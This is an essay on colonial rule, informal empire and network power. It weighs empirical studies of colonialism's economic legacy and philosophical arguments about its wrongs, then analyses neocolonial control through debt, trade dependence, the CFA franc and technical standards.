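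It is also unclear what to compare colonial rule with. Without any contact with Europe, India would presumably have got railways much later. But Japan, which was not under British rule, opened its first railway in 1872 with a British loan and British engineers.

Butt suggests comparing colonialism with a world in which the two peoples dealt with each other extensively, but by consent and without exploitation. The choice of comparison can change whether colonial rule appears to have improved welfare. Suppose a country's average income would have been 100 without contact, reached 130 under colonial rule, and would have been 170 with voluntary trade and borrowing. Colonial rule then left people 30 better off than no contact would have, but 40 worse off than voluntary dealings would have. Better statistics would not show which comparison matters, because that depends on how the colonizers ought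 to have treated the people they met. Fair dealing may never have been likely, as a defender of empire could object, but that does not reduce what the colonizers owe, just as a car thief owes no less because he would never have bought the car.

### Islands and the wind

The result most favourable to colonial rule comes from Feyrer and Sacerdote (2006), in *Colonialism and Modern Income*. They compared how long 80 islands had been colonies with their income per head in 2000, and estimated that each extra century of colonial rule was associated with about 41 per cent more income and with lower infant mortality.

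Feyrer and Sacerdote used wind to rule out the possibility that Europeans took the best islands first and kept them longest. Wind served as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. It made some islands far easier for sailing ships to reach, which influenced how early they became colonies, but it should matter little to incomes now that ships have engines. The estimate based on wind was close to the simple one.

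One weakness of the method is that wind predicts colonial history rather poorly. The F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was 6.0, and economists generally want at least 10. Another is that the wind also brought traders, who could have enriched an island without colonial rule.

Bertram (2007), in *Reappraising the Legacy of Colonialism*, found mistakes in Feyrer and Sacerdote's data. They gave the Cook Islands, which supplied ten of the 80 observations, thirteen years of colonial rule, although New Zealand had ruled the islands from 1901 to 1965. They also put income per head in part of American Samoa at $34,364, when the usual figure was about $5,000. Both errors favoured their conclusion by making poor islands look barely colonized and a colonized island look rich. Even so, Bertram thought they might be right, because they had found a similar pattern among larger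 countries. When Feyrer and Sacerdote published the study in 2009, they still described the relationship between years of colonial rule and income as robust.

Feyrer and Sacerdote were less sure of the reason. In 2006 they suggested that colonizers had made islands richer by introducing exports. In a 2007 draft they found no evidence for this, and pointed instead to government institutions and to the skills and schooling that settlers and missionaries had brought.

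Every island in the original sample except Tonga had been a colony, so even with perfect data the study could compare only longer colonial rule with shorter, not colonies with free islands. The period of rule mattered as well as its length. Years of rule before 1700 had no measurable effect on income, and Bertram notes that the same was true of years in the twentieth century, when imperial governments talked most about trusteeship. Islands that were still dependencies in 2000 were considerably richer, which Bertram attributes to aid, access to jobs in the ruling country and the business opportunities that come with their special status. Some of them had chosen to remain dependencies, including Bermuda, the richest island in the sample, which voted against independence in 1995.

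These averages also leave out the dead. Feyrer and Sacerdote mention that the native Taino population of Puerto Rico fell from an estimated 60,000 to 1,500 within about twenty-five years of Spanish settlement. If newcomers replace an island's inhabitants and prosper, its average income rises, but the original inhabitants have gained nothing. Feyrer and Sacerdote acknowledge that they measured only the living standards of people alive today, and that Pacific islanders may have lost more than they gained since Europeans arrived.

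### Where settlers survived

A more famous study uses death rates instead of wind. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argued in 2001 that Europeans settled where they could survive and set up institutions there that protected property. They argued that where disease killed many Europeans, the colonizers set up institutions for extracting wealth, which often outlasted colonial rule. The three economists compared 64 former colonies, using the death rates of early European soldiers, sailors and clergy as an instrument for how well each country protects property today. They concluded that institutions explain much of the income gap between rich and poor former colonies.

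The economist David Albouy objected in 2012 that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. Acemoglu and his colleagues had borrowed rates for the other 36 from other countries, sometimes on doubtful grounds. They had also mixed soldiers on campaign, who died at higher rates, with soldiers in barracks. After Albouy corrected for these problems, the link between settler deaths and institutions was too weak to support the conclusion. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that their result survived reasonable corrections. Other critics doubt that settler deaths are a valid instrument, because the diseases that killed settlers may still be making people poorer.

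If the theory is right, it explains why some former colonies are richer than others, but it doesn't show whether colonization benefited the colonized. In many of the richer ones, such as the United States and Australia, settlers took most of the land from its inhabitants.

### Princes and officials in India

Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, compared districts that British officials governed with districts they left to Indian princes. Farms were more productive in the British districts, but the British had annexed places with more rain and less barren land. Iyer therefore looked at annexations that had nothing to do with the quality of the land. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir, and he refused to recognize adopted heirs.

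Using these deaths as an instrument, Iyer found that direct British rule had left districts with fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence, and with more poverty and infant mortality. The result depends on only eight states where a ruler died without an heir in those years, and Dalhousie annexed four of them. But such deaths made no difference to how districts fared once the British had dropped the policy, which supports Iyer's view that British rule, and not something else about these states, was responsible.

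One possible reason is turnover. Mill hoped that Britain could supply India with one good despot after another, but it may have replaced them too quickly. British India had 24 governors-general between 1858 and 1947, while the average princely state had four or five rulers. In 1936 two-thirds of British district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. A prince could expect to see the results of a school he built. He also had reason to fear the British, who deposed rulers for misgovernment in 21 of the 71 states Iyer studied. The states where this happened did no better than the British districts. Iyer suggests that the threat of removal made other princes govern more carefully, although the threat did not come from their subjects.

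Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the comparison with newer census data and concluded that the gaps had closed by 2001. They credit Indian programmes aimed at districts with poor services. By 2011 the estimated gaps in roads and middle schools had almost vanished. The estimated gap in high schools was 7 percentage points in 1991 and 8 in 2011, but both figures are too uncertain to show that there was a gap. Iyer and Weir also report that other researchers have found the British districts ahead in some respects, including women's empowerment and equality between castes.

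Britain controlled the princes' foreign and defence policy, so both the districts the princes governed and those Britain governed directly were under colonial rule. Iyer says her comparison of the two cannot show how India would have fared without colonial rule.

### Forced labour in Peru, Java and the Congo

Spain's colonial government in Peru drafted workers for its silver and mercury mines from 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita. According to MIT News, some 200 communities each had to send one-seventh of their workers, most of whom were farmers. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compares districts on either side of the mita's boundary. Households inside the boundary now consume about 25 per cent less than those outside, and stunted growth in children is about 6 percentage points more common. Iyer and Weir cite later research that found the gap in consumption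 just as large twenty years on.

But the people outside the boundary were Spanish subjects too. Dell found that more large landowners lived among them, which she thinks left them better off in the long run, partly because landowners wanted roads. So the study shows that the draft did lasting damage compared with another colonial arrangement, but it doesn't compare either one with freedom from Spanish rule.

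Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken found nearly the opposite in Java in 2020. From the 1830s, the Dutch made Javanese peasants grow sugar cane for colonial factories. Places near those factories are now richer, better educated and more industrial than similar places where the Dutch could have built a factory but did not. The factories needed transport and attracted other businesses, some of which may otherwise have set up elsewhere on the island. Many of the peasants died before they could benefit. Pim de Zwart and colleagues found in 2022 that death rates in nineteenth-century Java were higher where the Dutch demanded more forced labour.

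In King Leopold's Congo, private companies ran two large rubber concessions from 1892 to 1906. They built almost nothing, since collecting wild rubber required little except labour. Lowes and Montero found in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021) that people inside the old boundaries are now less educated, poorer and less healthy than people just outside. The companies had killed village chiefs who resisted and replaced them with men who would enforce the rubber quotas. Chiefs in these areas are still 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they provide fewer services. People from the concessions also trust each other more, perhaps because they have had to manage with little help from their chiefs. Their neighbours across the boundary also lived under Leopold, so the comparison probably understates the harm he did.

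### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible, because colonizers did very different things. The Dutch built factories in Java, and the rubber companies left the Congo with worse chiefs. Policies mattered even within one colony. Iyer and Weir found that, more than sixty years after colonial rule ended, crop yields were about 20 per cent higher in Indian districts where the British had not relied on landlords to collect the land tax. The effect of longer colonial rule also varied. The islands that were ruled for longer had higher incomes, but Bertram cites research by Kapur and Kim finding that Indian districts ruled for longer by the British did worse.

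None of these studies compares colonial rule with independence. Iyer explains that this comparison is very difficult because empires may also have affected countries they did not govern, which leaves no unaffected group to compare with the colonies. The studies of the islands and Peru compare colonized places with each other, so they cannot show whether colonialism was better or worse than independence. Nobody knows whether colonial rule as a whole raised or lowered welfare, though there is little doubt that it did terrible harm to the Taino and to the Congolese under Leopold.

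### If colonial rule did people good

If colonial rule somewhere left people better off than they would otherwise have been, a defender might say that the benefits justified the rule, all things considered. Butt replies that a net benefit would be enough only for the crudest consequentialists, who judge acts purely by their results. Even they should ask whether people could have had the benefits without the rule. If foreign loans and engineers could have given Java its railways, the railways do not justify forced labour. The defence is strongest where only foreign rule could have prevented a disaster, but even there the people may have a complaint that counts against the rule, even if the benefits outweigh it.

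Defenders of colonial rule can't use its benefits to excuse the rulers either, because excuses depend on what people knew and intended, not on how things turned out. A Dutch sugar official in 1840 was not trying to improve school attendance in 2000, so that improvement doesn't excuse him. He also couldn't easily plead that everyone accepted colonial practices at the time, since Denis Diderot and Adam Smith had criticized them decades earlier. Butt separates whether colonizers were bad people from whether they treated others unjustly, and excuses concern only the first question. A missionary who sincerely wanted to help, for example, may deserve little blame for taking part in a system that was still unjust.

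Brian Wong argues in *On Relational Injustice* that benefits like these do not lessen the wrong of colonialism. He imagines a racist manager who turns a homeless man away from a shelter on a freezing night. The shelter then collapses and kills everyone inside. The manager's racism saved the man's life, but he can still resent it. Wong thinks material gains cannot make up for unequal treatment, because they do not make the two people equals. He adds that colonizers mostly acted for their own profit, and compares them to a burglar who accidentally wakes a householder in time to escape an exploding microwave. The burglar is not entitled to keep the stolen money as a reward.

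In both examples the benefit is an accident, so they are less convincing against a ruler who builds schools to educate people. Wong also defines relational injustice as unequal status that rests on prejudice against a group and is built into formal institutions. This definition fits most real colonies, but not Valentini's Swedes.

A medical case is a closer analogy to benevolent rule. Anna Mohr, a patient in Minnesota, agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon decided that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the state's supreme court accepted that he had operated skilfully and in good faith, but held that operating without her consent was still a battery. The benefit to her could only reduce the damages. Similarly, a foreign government that ruled well might owe people less than one that ruled badly, but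 might still have wronged them by ruling without their consent.

Mohr's case shows that a benefit need not cancel a wrong, but not that a people has the same right to refuse a government as a patient has to refuse an operation. Stilz and Renzo try to establish that second claim.

Some people in former colonies are glad of what colonial rule brought, but this doesn't show that they have forgiven it or that there was nothing to forgive. As Wong points out, people can be glad of an outcome and still think that someone wronged them in bringing it about. A patient in Mohr's position, for example, might be glad that her hearing improved but still choose a different surgeon next time.

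### What the rulers would still owe

Even if colonial rule brought benefits, they would not necessarily reduce the compensation its rulers owe, because the people who benefited were often not the people who suffered. A modern school in Java does not compensate a peasant who died in the cane fields. In 2013 Britain agreed to compensate more than 5,000 Kenyans for torture and other abuse during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s, and it would have been absurd to deduct the value of Kenya's railways from their payments.

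Claims by people born later face the nonidentity problem. Colonialism changed who met and had children with whom, so hardly anyone now living in a former colony would exist without it. This makes it hard to say that colonialism made them worse off. Butt discusses this as a difficulty for reparations, but defenders of empire face the same difficulty. If an Indian woman would never have been born without colonial rule, they cannot claim that it made her richer than she would otherwise have been.

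One way around the problem is to say that the claim belongs to a people or a state, which can outlive its members. Butt also describes an argument by Ypi and two colleagues that does not depend on harm. They argue that governing a colony made its inhabitants members of a larger political society and so entitled them to a fair share of what that society produced, but that independence cut them off before they received it. If this is right, a former ruler could owe enormous sums to a people that became richer under its rule.

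Wong accepts that colonizers could in principle make up for relational injustice, but only under demanding conditions. The two sides would have to become equals, both would have to accept the compensation as adequate, and the wrongdoer would have to offer it out of a sincere wish to make amends. A foreign government that builds hospitals but refuses to leave does not meet the first condition, however generous it is, because it is still committing the wrong it would need to make up for.

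### If colonial rule did harm

If researchers instead showed that colonial rule had made nearly everyone worse off, that would be a further reason to condemn the empires. But like the record of their atrocities, it would not show that benevolent rule by outsiders is wrong.

Evidence of harm would matter more to a people deciding whether to trust a particular foreign ruler. Leopold won the other European powers' acceptance of his rule in the Congo partly by promising to end the slave trade. A people that hears similar promises cannot easily tell beforehand whether they are sincere, so it has good reason to insist on the power to dismiss the ruler.

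## Informal empire and neocolonialism: control without governors

The power to dismiss a foreign ruler does not free a people from control by a foreign customer or creditor. No British official governed Brazil when it became independent in 1822, but Britain's conditions for recognising Brazil included a treaty that held the tariff on British goods at 15 per cent until 1844. Britain had obtained similar terms in 1810 from the Portuguese court, then in exile in Rio de Janeiro, in a treaty whose obligations were to be "perpetual and immutable".

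### Trade without annexation

*Informal Empire* uses the term "informal empire" for British political influence, sometimes amounting to control, in places where Britain had no formal sovereignty. Gallagher and Robinson (1953) made the idea famous in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*. They thought historians who studied only the official colonies were like people judging an iceberg by the part above the water.

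Gallagher and Robinson argued that British governments wanted secure conditions for trade throughout the nineteenth century, and took over a territory only when they could not get them otherwise. They summed up the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". Most earlier historians believed that the British lost interest in empire in the middle of the century, when their belief in free trade was strongest, and recovered it after about 1880. Gallagher and Robinson pointed out that Britain took New Zealand, Natal, the Punjab and Hong Kong, among other places, between 1841 and 1851, and that in the 1880s ministers repeatedly looked for ways to avoid annexing parts of Africa.

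Britain pressed weaker states to sign treaties of free trade and friendship, and kept the Boer republics of southern Africa dependent on British ports by cutting them off from the sea. Once a country's economy relied on foreign trade, Britain often had no need to apply pressure. In Argentina and Brazil, the classes that lived off the trade worked in local politics to preserve the conditions for it. British investors hoped to make the American Midwest dependent in the same way, but American industrialists won protective tariffs over the objections of regions that relied on trade with Britain.

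Other historians objected that mid-Victorian ministers were less willing to assert British supremacy than the thesis suggests. The thesis is also hard to disprove if both annexing a territory and declining to annex it count as evidence for it. The American case shows that a country can trade heavily with a stronger one, and borrow from it, while keeping control of its own policy.

### How Egypt's creditors came to govern it

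In the 1860s and 1870s Egypt's ruler, the khedive Ismail, borrowed heavily from European banks to pay for railways, canals and palaces. In 1875 he sold his shares in the Suez Canal to the British government, and in April 1876 he suspended payments on debts of about £90 million. His creditors' representatives formed a commission that collected part of the taxes directly. Britain and France then installed two controllers, one for Egypt's revenue and one for its spending. In 1878 an Englishman became finance minister and a Frenchman took over public works. When Ismail dismissed both ministers the following year, the two powers persuaded the Ottoman sultan, Egypt's nominal overlord, to depose him.

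Under a settlement of 1880, about half the Egyptian government's revenue went to creditors. An army colonel, Ahmed Urabi, led a revolt in 1881, and the chamber of deputies soon demanded the right to vote on the other half, but the foreign controllers objected even to that. Britain bombarded Alexandria in July 1882 and defeated Urabi's army in September.

Gallagher and Robinson say the British invaded Egypt for several reasons, including the canal, the bondholders' money and fear that France would move in first. The government meant to restore the khedive's authority and leave, but the invasion had damaged the Egyptian state so badly that only British force could keep it going. Gladstone, the prime minister, remarked gloomily, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government." The last British troops did not leave until 1956.

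It is hard to say when alien rule began in Egypt. Foreigners were running the treasury four years before the invasion. Egypt still had a khedive and ministers afterwards, but ministers who ignored British "advice" lost their posts. Gallagher and Robinson seem right that formal and informal empire differed in degree. Ismail had signed for the loans without consulting the peasants whose taxes would repay them. Even if the lenders were entitled to repayment, as a defender of the controllers could argue, that would not entitle them to choose a country's finance minister.

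### Independence in name

Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957 and became its first president, thought that many African states were in roughly the position Egypt had been in before 1882. In *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965), he defined a neocolonial state as one that is independent in theory, but whose "economic system and thus its political policy is directed from outside". The outsiders might keep troops in the country, pay part of its government's costs, supply its senior civil servants or control its foreign exchange through the banks. They were often the former colonizers, but Nkrumah thought that the United States had replaced France in South Vietnam, and that financial companies belonging to no particular state controlled the Congo.

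Nkrumah welcomed foreign investors who followed a plan drawn up by the host government, and thought they might even earn more that way. "The question is one of power," he wrote. A foreign investor could not answer this complaint by being generous. But Nkrumah also argued that neocolonialism impoverishes people, and whether it does depends on the facts of each case.

Kwame Nkrumah considered neocolonialism the worst form of imperialism because it gave outsiders "power without responsibility". He argued that a colonial government at least had to justify its actions to its own public. Mill, who knew how little English voters noticed about India, would probably have thought this too kind to colonial governments. But the comparison is right in one respect, because a people under informal control may find it hard to prove who made a decision, or even that a foreigner made it.

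Nkrumah recognized that such control has limits, since even a weak state might have "the ability to change masters" while the great powers competed for influence. Ghana borrowed American money to build a dam on the Volta while accepting aid from the Soviet Union. Nkrumah thought small states could do little more than this on their own, and wanted a united Africa large enough to bargain as an equal.

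### Members with extra duties

The political theorist Adom Getachew argues in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) that international institutions can also subordinate a state by admitting it. She calls this "unequal integration", in which a state joins international society with heavier obligations and weaker protection than other members. When Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923, it had to make special commitments to suppress slavery and limit arms imports. Britain and France used forced labour in their colonies without facing similar conditions. In 1935 Italy told the League that Ethiopia had broken its promises and was unfit for membership, and then invaded. The League imposed sanctions that did not cover oil, and lifted them after Italy won.

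Liberia had belonged to the League from the start. In 1926 it leased up to a million acres to Firestone, an American tyre company, and took a loan of $5 million from one of the company's subsidiaries, on terms that put American advisers in charge of its finances. After the inquiry into slavery that recommended foreign district commissioners, the League offered help on condition that foreign advisers supervised the government. Liberia suspended payments on the loan and would accept the plan only with reservations, and in 1934 the League withdrew it. Nobody sent warships to collect the debt, so Liberia, unlike Egypt, defied its creditors and kept its independence.

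The accusations had a basis in fact. Slavery existed in Ethiopia, and Liberian officials had shipped forced workers to a Spanish island. Those workers had good reason to want foreigners to investigate. Getachew's argument is strongest as a complaint about double standards, because the governments supervising Liberia would not have let Liberia inspect their colonies.

### The arithmetic of dependence

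In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can produce this kind of power without any treaty. A sovereign state can stop trading with another, and the threat to do so gives it influence if the other country would lose a lot and could not easily find new partners.

Suppose country A sends 40 per cent of its exports to country B, and exports make up 30 per cent of A's economy. A then stands to lose 12 per cent of its output (0.40 × 0.30) if B stops buying. The same goods are 2 per cent of B's imports, and imports equal 20 per cent of B's economy, so B stands to lose 0.4 per cent (0.02 × 0.20). The lost trade has the same value for both countries, but its share of A's economy is thirty times as large because B's economy is thirty times the size of A's.

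B may never have to mention this. A's ministers can work it out themselves, and may drop a policy that B dislikes before anyone in B complains. If B does make a threat, A has reason to believe it, because B would lose so little by carrying it out.

A would lose the full 12 per cent only if it found no other buyers. If A could sell three-quarters of the goods elsewhere at a price 20 per cent lower, it would lose 3 per cent of its output in unsold goods and 1.8 per cent in lower prices, or 4.8 per cent altogether. Finding other customers in advance therefore weakens B's hold on A, even if B's intentions stay the same.

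In trade, B's kindness can give it more power over A, even though kindness was supposed to make alien rule harmless. Hirschman saw that the more a country gains from trade with a partner, the more it would lose if that trade stopped. In the 1930s Germany bought farm products from south-eastern Europe, often at better prices than the farmers could get elsewhere, and paid in currency they could spend only in Germany. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for between 1 and 2 per cent of Germany's trade.

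### The CFA franc

Nkrumah listed control over foreign exchange among the methods of neocolonialism. The best-known example is the CFA franc, which France created in 1945 for its African colonies and which is still in use. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Franc Zone* (2025), the zone now has three currencies: the West African CFA franc, which eight countries use, the Central African CFA franc, which six use, and the Comorian franc.

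The West African and Central African francs are both fixed at 655.957 to the euro. To hold that rate, their central banks must exchange francs for euros on demand. If one of them ran out of euros, the French Treasury would supply more, without limit. In return, for decades, the African central banks kept a large share of their reserves at the French Treasury and had French representatives on their boards.

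Ruben Nizard, an economist quoted in Africanews' *Reform of West Africa CFA* (2019), called the fixed exchange rate "a great benefit" because it protects exporters and investors from currency swings. But a central bank that promises a fixed exchange rate cannot keep its interest rates far from the eurozone's for long, since people would move their money to wherever it earned more. The European Central Bank therefore strongly influences the cost of borrowing in Senegal, although it sets its rates to suit Europe.

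The members could not change the rate by themselves either. In January 1994 the CFA franc lost half its value overnight. African governments announced the devaluation, but France had warned them that it would stop supporting countries that had no agreement with the International Monetary Fund. In allAfrica's *The CFA Franc Is Not a Currency. It Is a Constitutional Constraint* (2026), Loic Gapin recalls its effect on his father, a civil servant who had already stopped driving because he could not afford fuel. The devaluation helped farmers who sold cotton and cocoa abroad, and many economists thought it overdue, but France had still pressed the governments into it.

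In December 2019 the West African members and France agreed on a reform. Africanews (2019) reported that the members would no longer have to keep half their reserves in the French Treasury, that France would give up its seat on the currency union's board, and that the currency would become the Eco. The peg and the guarantee stayed. The agreement did not cover Central Africa, where France still appoints one of the central bank's seven governors.

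The West African notes are still CFA francs in 2026. ECOWAS is a bloc of twelve West African states, five of which use the CFA franc. In July it confirmed that it wants to launch its own Eco in 2027, starting with the countries that are ready. *Eco 2027* (Mapelli, 2026) notes that only four of the twelve would have met all the main economic criteria, based on estimates for 2025. This Eco would have a floating exchange rate, so the CFA members would gain more control over their monetary policy but lose the stability of the peg. They may not join at the start. *ECOWAS Reaffirms 2027 Target for Single Currency* (2026) lists their participation among the questions still open before a December summit.

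Nairametrics' *The CFA franc needs a voluntary exit mechanism* (2025) argues that France and the West African members should plan a transition before a crisis forces one. It cites an $8.4 billion fall in the union's reserves during 2022 and 2023. The danger has since receded. Mapelli reports that the reserves covered 7.8 months of imports in February 2026, well above the three months ECOWAS requires.

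The French Foreign Ministry denies that France imposes the CFA franc, arguing that any member may leave. Guinea, Mauritania and Madagascar have left for good, Mali left and came back, and Guinea-Bissau, once a Portuguese colony, chose to join. But when Guinea chose immediate independence in 1958, France withdrew its officials and aid, and after Guinea issued its own currency in 1960, French intelligence agents flooded the country with forged notes. France does nothing like this now. The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger expelled French troops and, in January 2025, left ECOWAS, yet they still use the CFA franc. They may value its stability or fear what would happen to people's savings without it.

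*WAEMU at a Crossroads* describes the criticism of the system as sometimes economic but "more often political and even emotional". That is probably true, but it does not refute the criticism, since wanting to control one's own currency is a political aim. In West Africa, the critics had a stronger case against France in 1994 than they do now. The ties that remain there are mainly France's promise to supply euros and a link to interest rates that France does not set.

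### Dependent, rich and willing

Nkrumah wrote that neocolonialism had nowhere succeeded in raising living standards. If dependence on a foreign power is enough to make a country neocolonial, South Korea and Taiwan are counterexamples. Both relied on American aid in the 1950s and on American customers later, and both became rich. But their success disproves only his claim about living standards. A country can grow rich while a foreign government decides some of its policies, just as colonial subjects might grow rich under a benevolent ruler.

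Dependence also does not always determine a country's policies. In 2003 Canada sent more than four-fifths of its exports to the United States but still refused to join the invasion of Iraq. In June 2025, when the United States took about three-quarters of its exports, Canada dropped a tax on digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada's exposure was similar both times, but in 2025 the American president was willing to use it.

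A defender of informal empire could also say that local leaders chose these arrangements. Ivory Coast's president, Alassane Ouattara, called the 2019 agreement on the CFA franc "a historic day for West Africa", and the Argentine landowners who kept their country open to British trade needed no British instructions. Nkrumah argued that the rulers of neocolonial states owed their power to foreign support rather than to their people. This is a serious charge where it is true, but as a general rule it lets a critic dismiss any African government that disagrees. A better test in each case would be whether voters could have removed the leaders who made the choice, and whether later leaders could have reversed it.

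Dependence can also run both ways. If A were the only supplier of a metal that B's factories needed, B could lose much more than the 0.4 per cent it spends on A's goods. Arab oil producers showed this in 1973, when they stopped selling oil to much larger economies. Hirschman later thought he had paid too little attention to how weaker countries escape. In a 1978 article he observed that a small country thinks constantly about its powerful partner, which is usually busy with other matters, and that the small country can use this advantage to reduce its dependence.

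### Do the accounts of colonial wrong cover neocolonialism?

Agrawal and Buchanan say that Ypi, Stilz and Renzo make neocolonialism unintelligible by concentrating on colonialism's political structure. Presumably, they think a state with its own government has already recovered what those three say colonialism took away.

But as Weltman notes, a wrong can be present in every case of colonialism without being unique to it, so it might also occur after independence. To show that these accounts cannot make sense of neocolonialism, Agrawal and Buchanan would have to show that none of the wrongs the accounts describe could occur in an independent state.

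Ypi's objection to political associations on unequal terms can apply to independent states. Ethiopia and Liberia had duties in the League of Nations that Britain did not. Before 2019, a French representative helped govern the West African central bank, while no West African helped govern the Bank of France. But her account fits ordinary trade poorly, because buying another country's coffee does not create a political association with it.

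Stilz argues from the interest that persistently alienated groups have in redrawing political boundaries. New boundaries would not have helped a country like Ghana, which already had its own when Nkrumah complained. Stilz's underlying reason, that people should be able to see their institutions as their own creation, applies better. Egyptians could hardly see their finance ministry that way when an Englishman ran it for foreign creditors. Less visible control is a harder case, since people who do not know that their ministers are following a lender's wishes may sincerely support them. Stilz could say, as with indoctrination, that such support carries little weight.

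Renzo comes closest to explaining neocolonialism, since he counts bribing a country's ministers as a way of controlling it. He thinks a country pressed into accepting bad terms still makes its own choice, which seems right about a single loan. But if the same lender sets conditions for every budget over twenty years, the country's citizens have decided very little about their own future, even though their parliament voted each time.

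Agrawal and Buchanan's account is also incomplete. The nonautonomy assumption may explain why foreign commissioners wanted to run Liberia's districts, but a country can threaten a trading partner without thinking that partner's ministers incompetent. The threat works better if the ministers can work out what would happen if they refused. Agrawal and Buchanan add that the colonizers' attitude was grounded in inequalities of power that persist today. If so, those inequalities may explain more about neocolonialism than the attitude does, and Agrawal and Buchanan's rivals can appeal to them too.

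### From influence to rule

Every country that trades has some influence over others, so a useful definition of informal control has to exclude most such influence. The cases suggest four questions to ask about any power that outsiders hold over a country.

Foreign influence becomes more like rule as it extends to matters that a people would otherwise settle through its own institutions. The controllers in Cairo affected how much the Egyptian government could spend on its army, whereas a foreign company that sells most of a country's soft drinks affects what people drink.

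A country's exit cost is what it would lose by leaving a supplier, partner or standard. If both sides would lose about as much, each has a reason to treat the other reasonably. In the example, the exit costs are one-sided, because A would lose up to 12 per cent of its output and B would lose 0.4 per cent, though A can reduce its loss by finding other buyers.

Philosophers call it domination when a weaker side is subject to a power that the stronger side can use at its discretion, even if the stronger side is behaving well. Rules reduce that discretion if the stronger side cannot change them alone and someone can enforce them against it. Such rules do not guarantee fair terms. Brazil's tariff treaty was definite and still restricted Brazil's choices.

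Foreign economic influence is not always directed by anyone. Egypt's creditors had a commission and two governments behind them, but thousands of importers in country B may buy country A's goods without any common plan. B can use their trade to pressure A only when its government decides to control them.

| Case | Reaches public decisions? | One-sided exit costs? | Used at discretion? | Directed by someone? |
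|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1876–1882 | Yes, including taxes and ministers | Yes | Largely | Yes, by Britain, France and the creditors |
| A's trade with B, with no demands from B | Only if A's ministers adjust to please B | Yes | It could be, unless a treaty prevents it | Not yet |
| West African CFA franc, 2026 | Yes, on money and interest rates | Probably | Less than before 2019 | Partly, since the European Central Bank acts for the eurozone |

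Most of the answers are matters of degree. A country with four clear yeses is close to alien rule even though, as Renzo would point out, nobody claims a legal right to govern it. The last question affects what the country can do about its position. Egyptians could at least demand that the controllers leave, but Senegalese borrowers hurt by a high interest rate set in Frankfurt cannot accuse anyone there of trying to govern Senegal. The same may be true of technical standards, which can limit a government's choices although nobody designed them to.

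## Technical standards and network power as government at a distance

A standard, in the broad sense, is a shared way of doing something that lets people deal with each other. Languages, units of measurement, file formats and trade rules are standards. Governments impose some by law, but many spread because newcomers want to deal with the people who already use them. In *Network Power* (2008), the American legal scholar David Singh Grewal argued that a standard can have power over people even when nobody orders them to adopt it.

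Grewal developed the idea partly to explain informal empire. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *Network Power* (2008), he said that formal empire is easy to understand, because somebody gives commands, but that nobody had properly explained how power works without them. He also wanted to know why people who eagerly join the global economy so often resent it.

### How a standard gains power

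People may adopt a standard for its own qualities or because others use it. Someone might learn Italian to read Dante, but most people who learn English want to study, trade or work with others who speak it. Each new speaker gives everyone else slightly more reason to learn it. As rival languages become less useful for international business, fewer people learn them, until English may be the only practical choice, even though none of the millions of people who brought this about chose that result.

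Whether people join a network voluntarily depends partly on what "voluntarily" means. Guzzini (2009), in *Network Power*, a review of Grewal's book, explains that Grewal calls the decision to join free, because people make it consciously, but not voluntary, because they would lose too much by refusing. Nobody threatens a Korean engineer who has to publish in English or go unread, but she has no acceptable alternative.

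A standard can also stop depending on the country that spread it. The British Empire and Hollywood helped make English a world language, but Grewal thinks it may have passed a "threshold of inevitability", because non-native speakers now learn it to talk to each other. They would go on using it even if the United States disappeared.

### When everyone adopts the standard they like less

An invented example shows how such a threshold works. Let s be the share of people who use standard X, and let the rest use its rival, Y. X is worth 4 + 10s to each user, and Y is worth 6 + 10(1 − s). The 4 and the 6 measure the quality of the standards themselves, so everyone prefers Y on its merits. The other terms measure the benefit of sharing a standard.

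| Share using X | Value of X to a user | Value of Y to a user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 14 | 6 |

Once s passes 0.6, X is the better choice for each person. Newcomers choose it and Y's users switch to it, until everyone uses X and gets 14. They would all have got 16 if everyone had used Y, but anyone who now went back to Y alone would get only 6.

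To bring Y back, more than 40 per cent of users would have to switch together, and everyone would get only about 10 while the two standards were evenly matched. Grewal therefore thinks that people usually need politics to resist a dominant standard. He points out that Hebrew came back into daily use because a group committed to it together, which they could not have done by deciding one at a time.

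X might reach a share of 0.6 by luck, or a government might push it there. Suppose X has a share of 0.45 and is losing users. If a government pays everyone who uses X an extra 4, the threshold falls to 0.4 and X starts to gain users. Once its share passes 0.6, the government can stop paying.

Because people differ in what they like, a loyal minority may keep a less popular standard alive, as Apple's customers did when most people used Windows. Katz, Shapiro and other economists, whose research is described in West's *Reconsidering the Assumptions for Tipping in Network Markets* (2000), concluded instead that the standard with the most users wins irrevocably. Still, Apple's customers could not ignore what everyone else used. More than three-quarters of Mac users apparently ran Microsoft Office, according to Public Ethics Radio's *Transcript of Episode 8, David Singh Grewal on Network Power*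 (2009). Economists also dispute how often an inferior standard wins. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better.

### Making a standard easier to live with

*Network Power* (Shepard, 2017) summarizes the three properties by which Grewal judges standards. Availability is how easily newcomers can start using a standard. Compatibility is how far people can use another standard and still deal with the same network. Malleability is how easily people can revise the standard.

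An open standard shuts out fewer people, but it also draws them away from rival standards faster, so availability is not always an advantage. Guzzini explains that a standard tends to crowd out alternatives when it is easy to join but hard to revise or combine with others.

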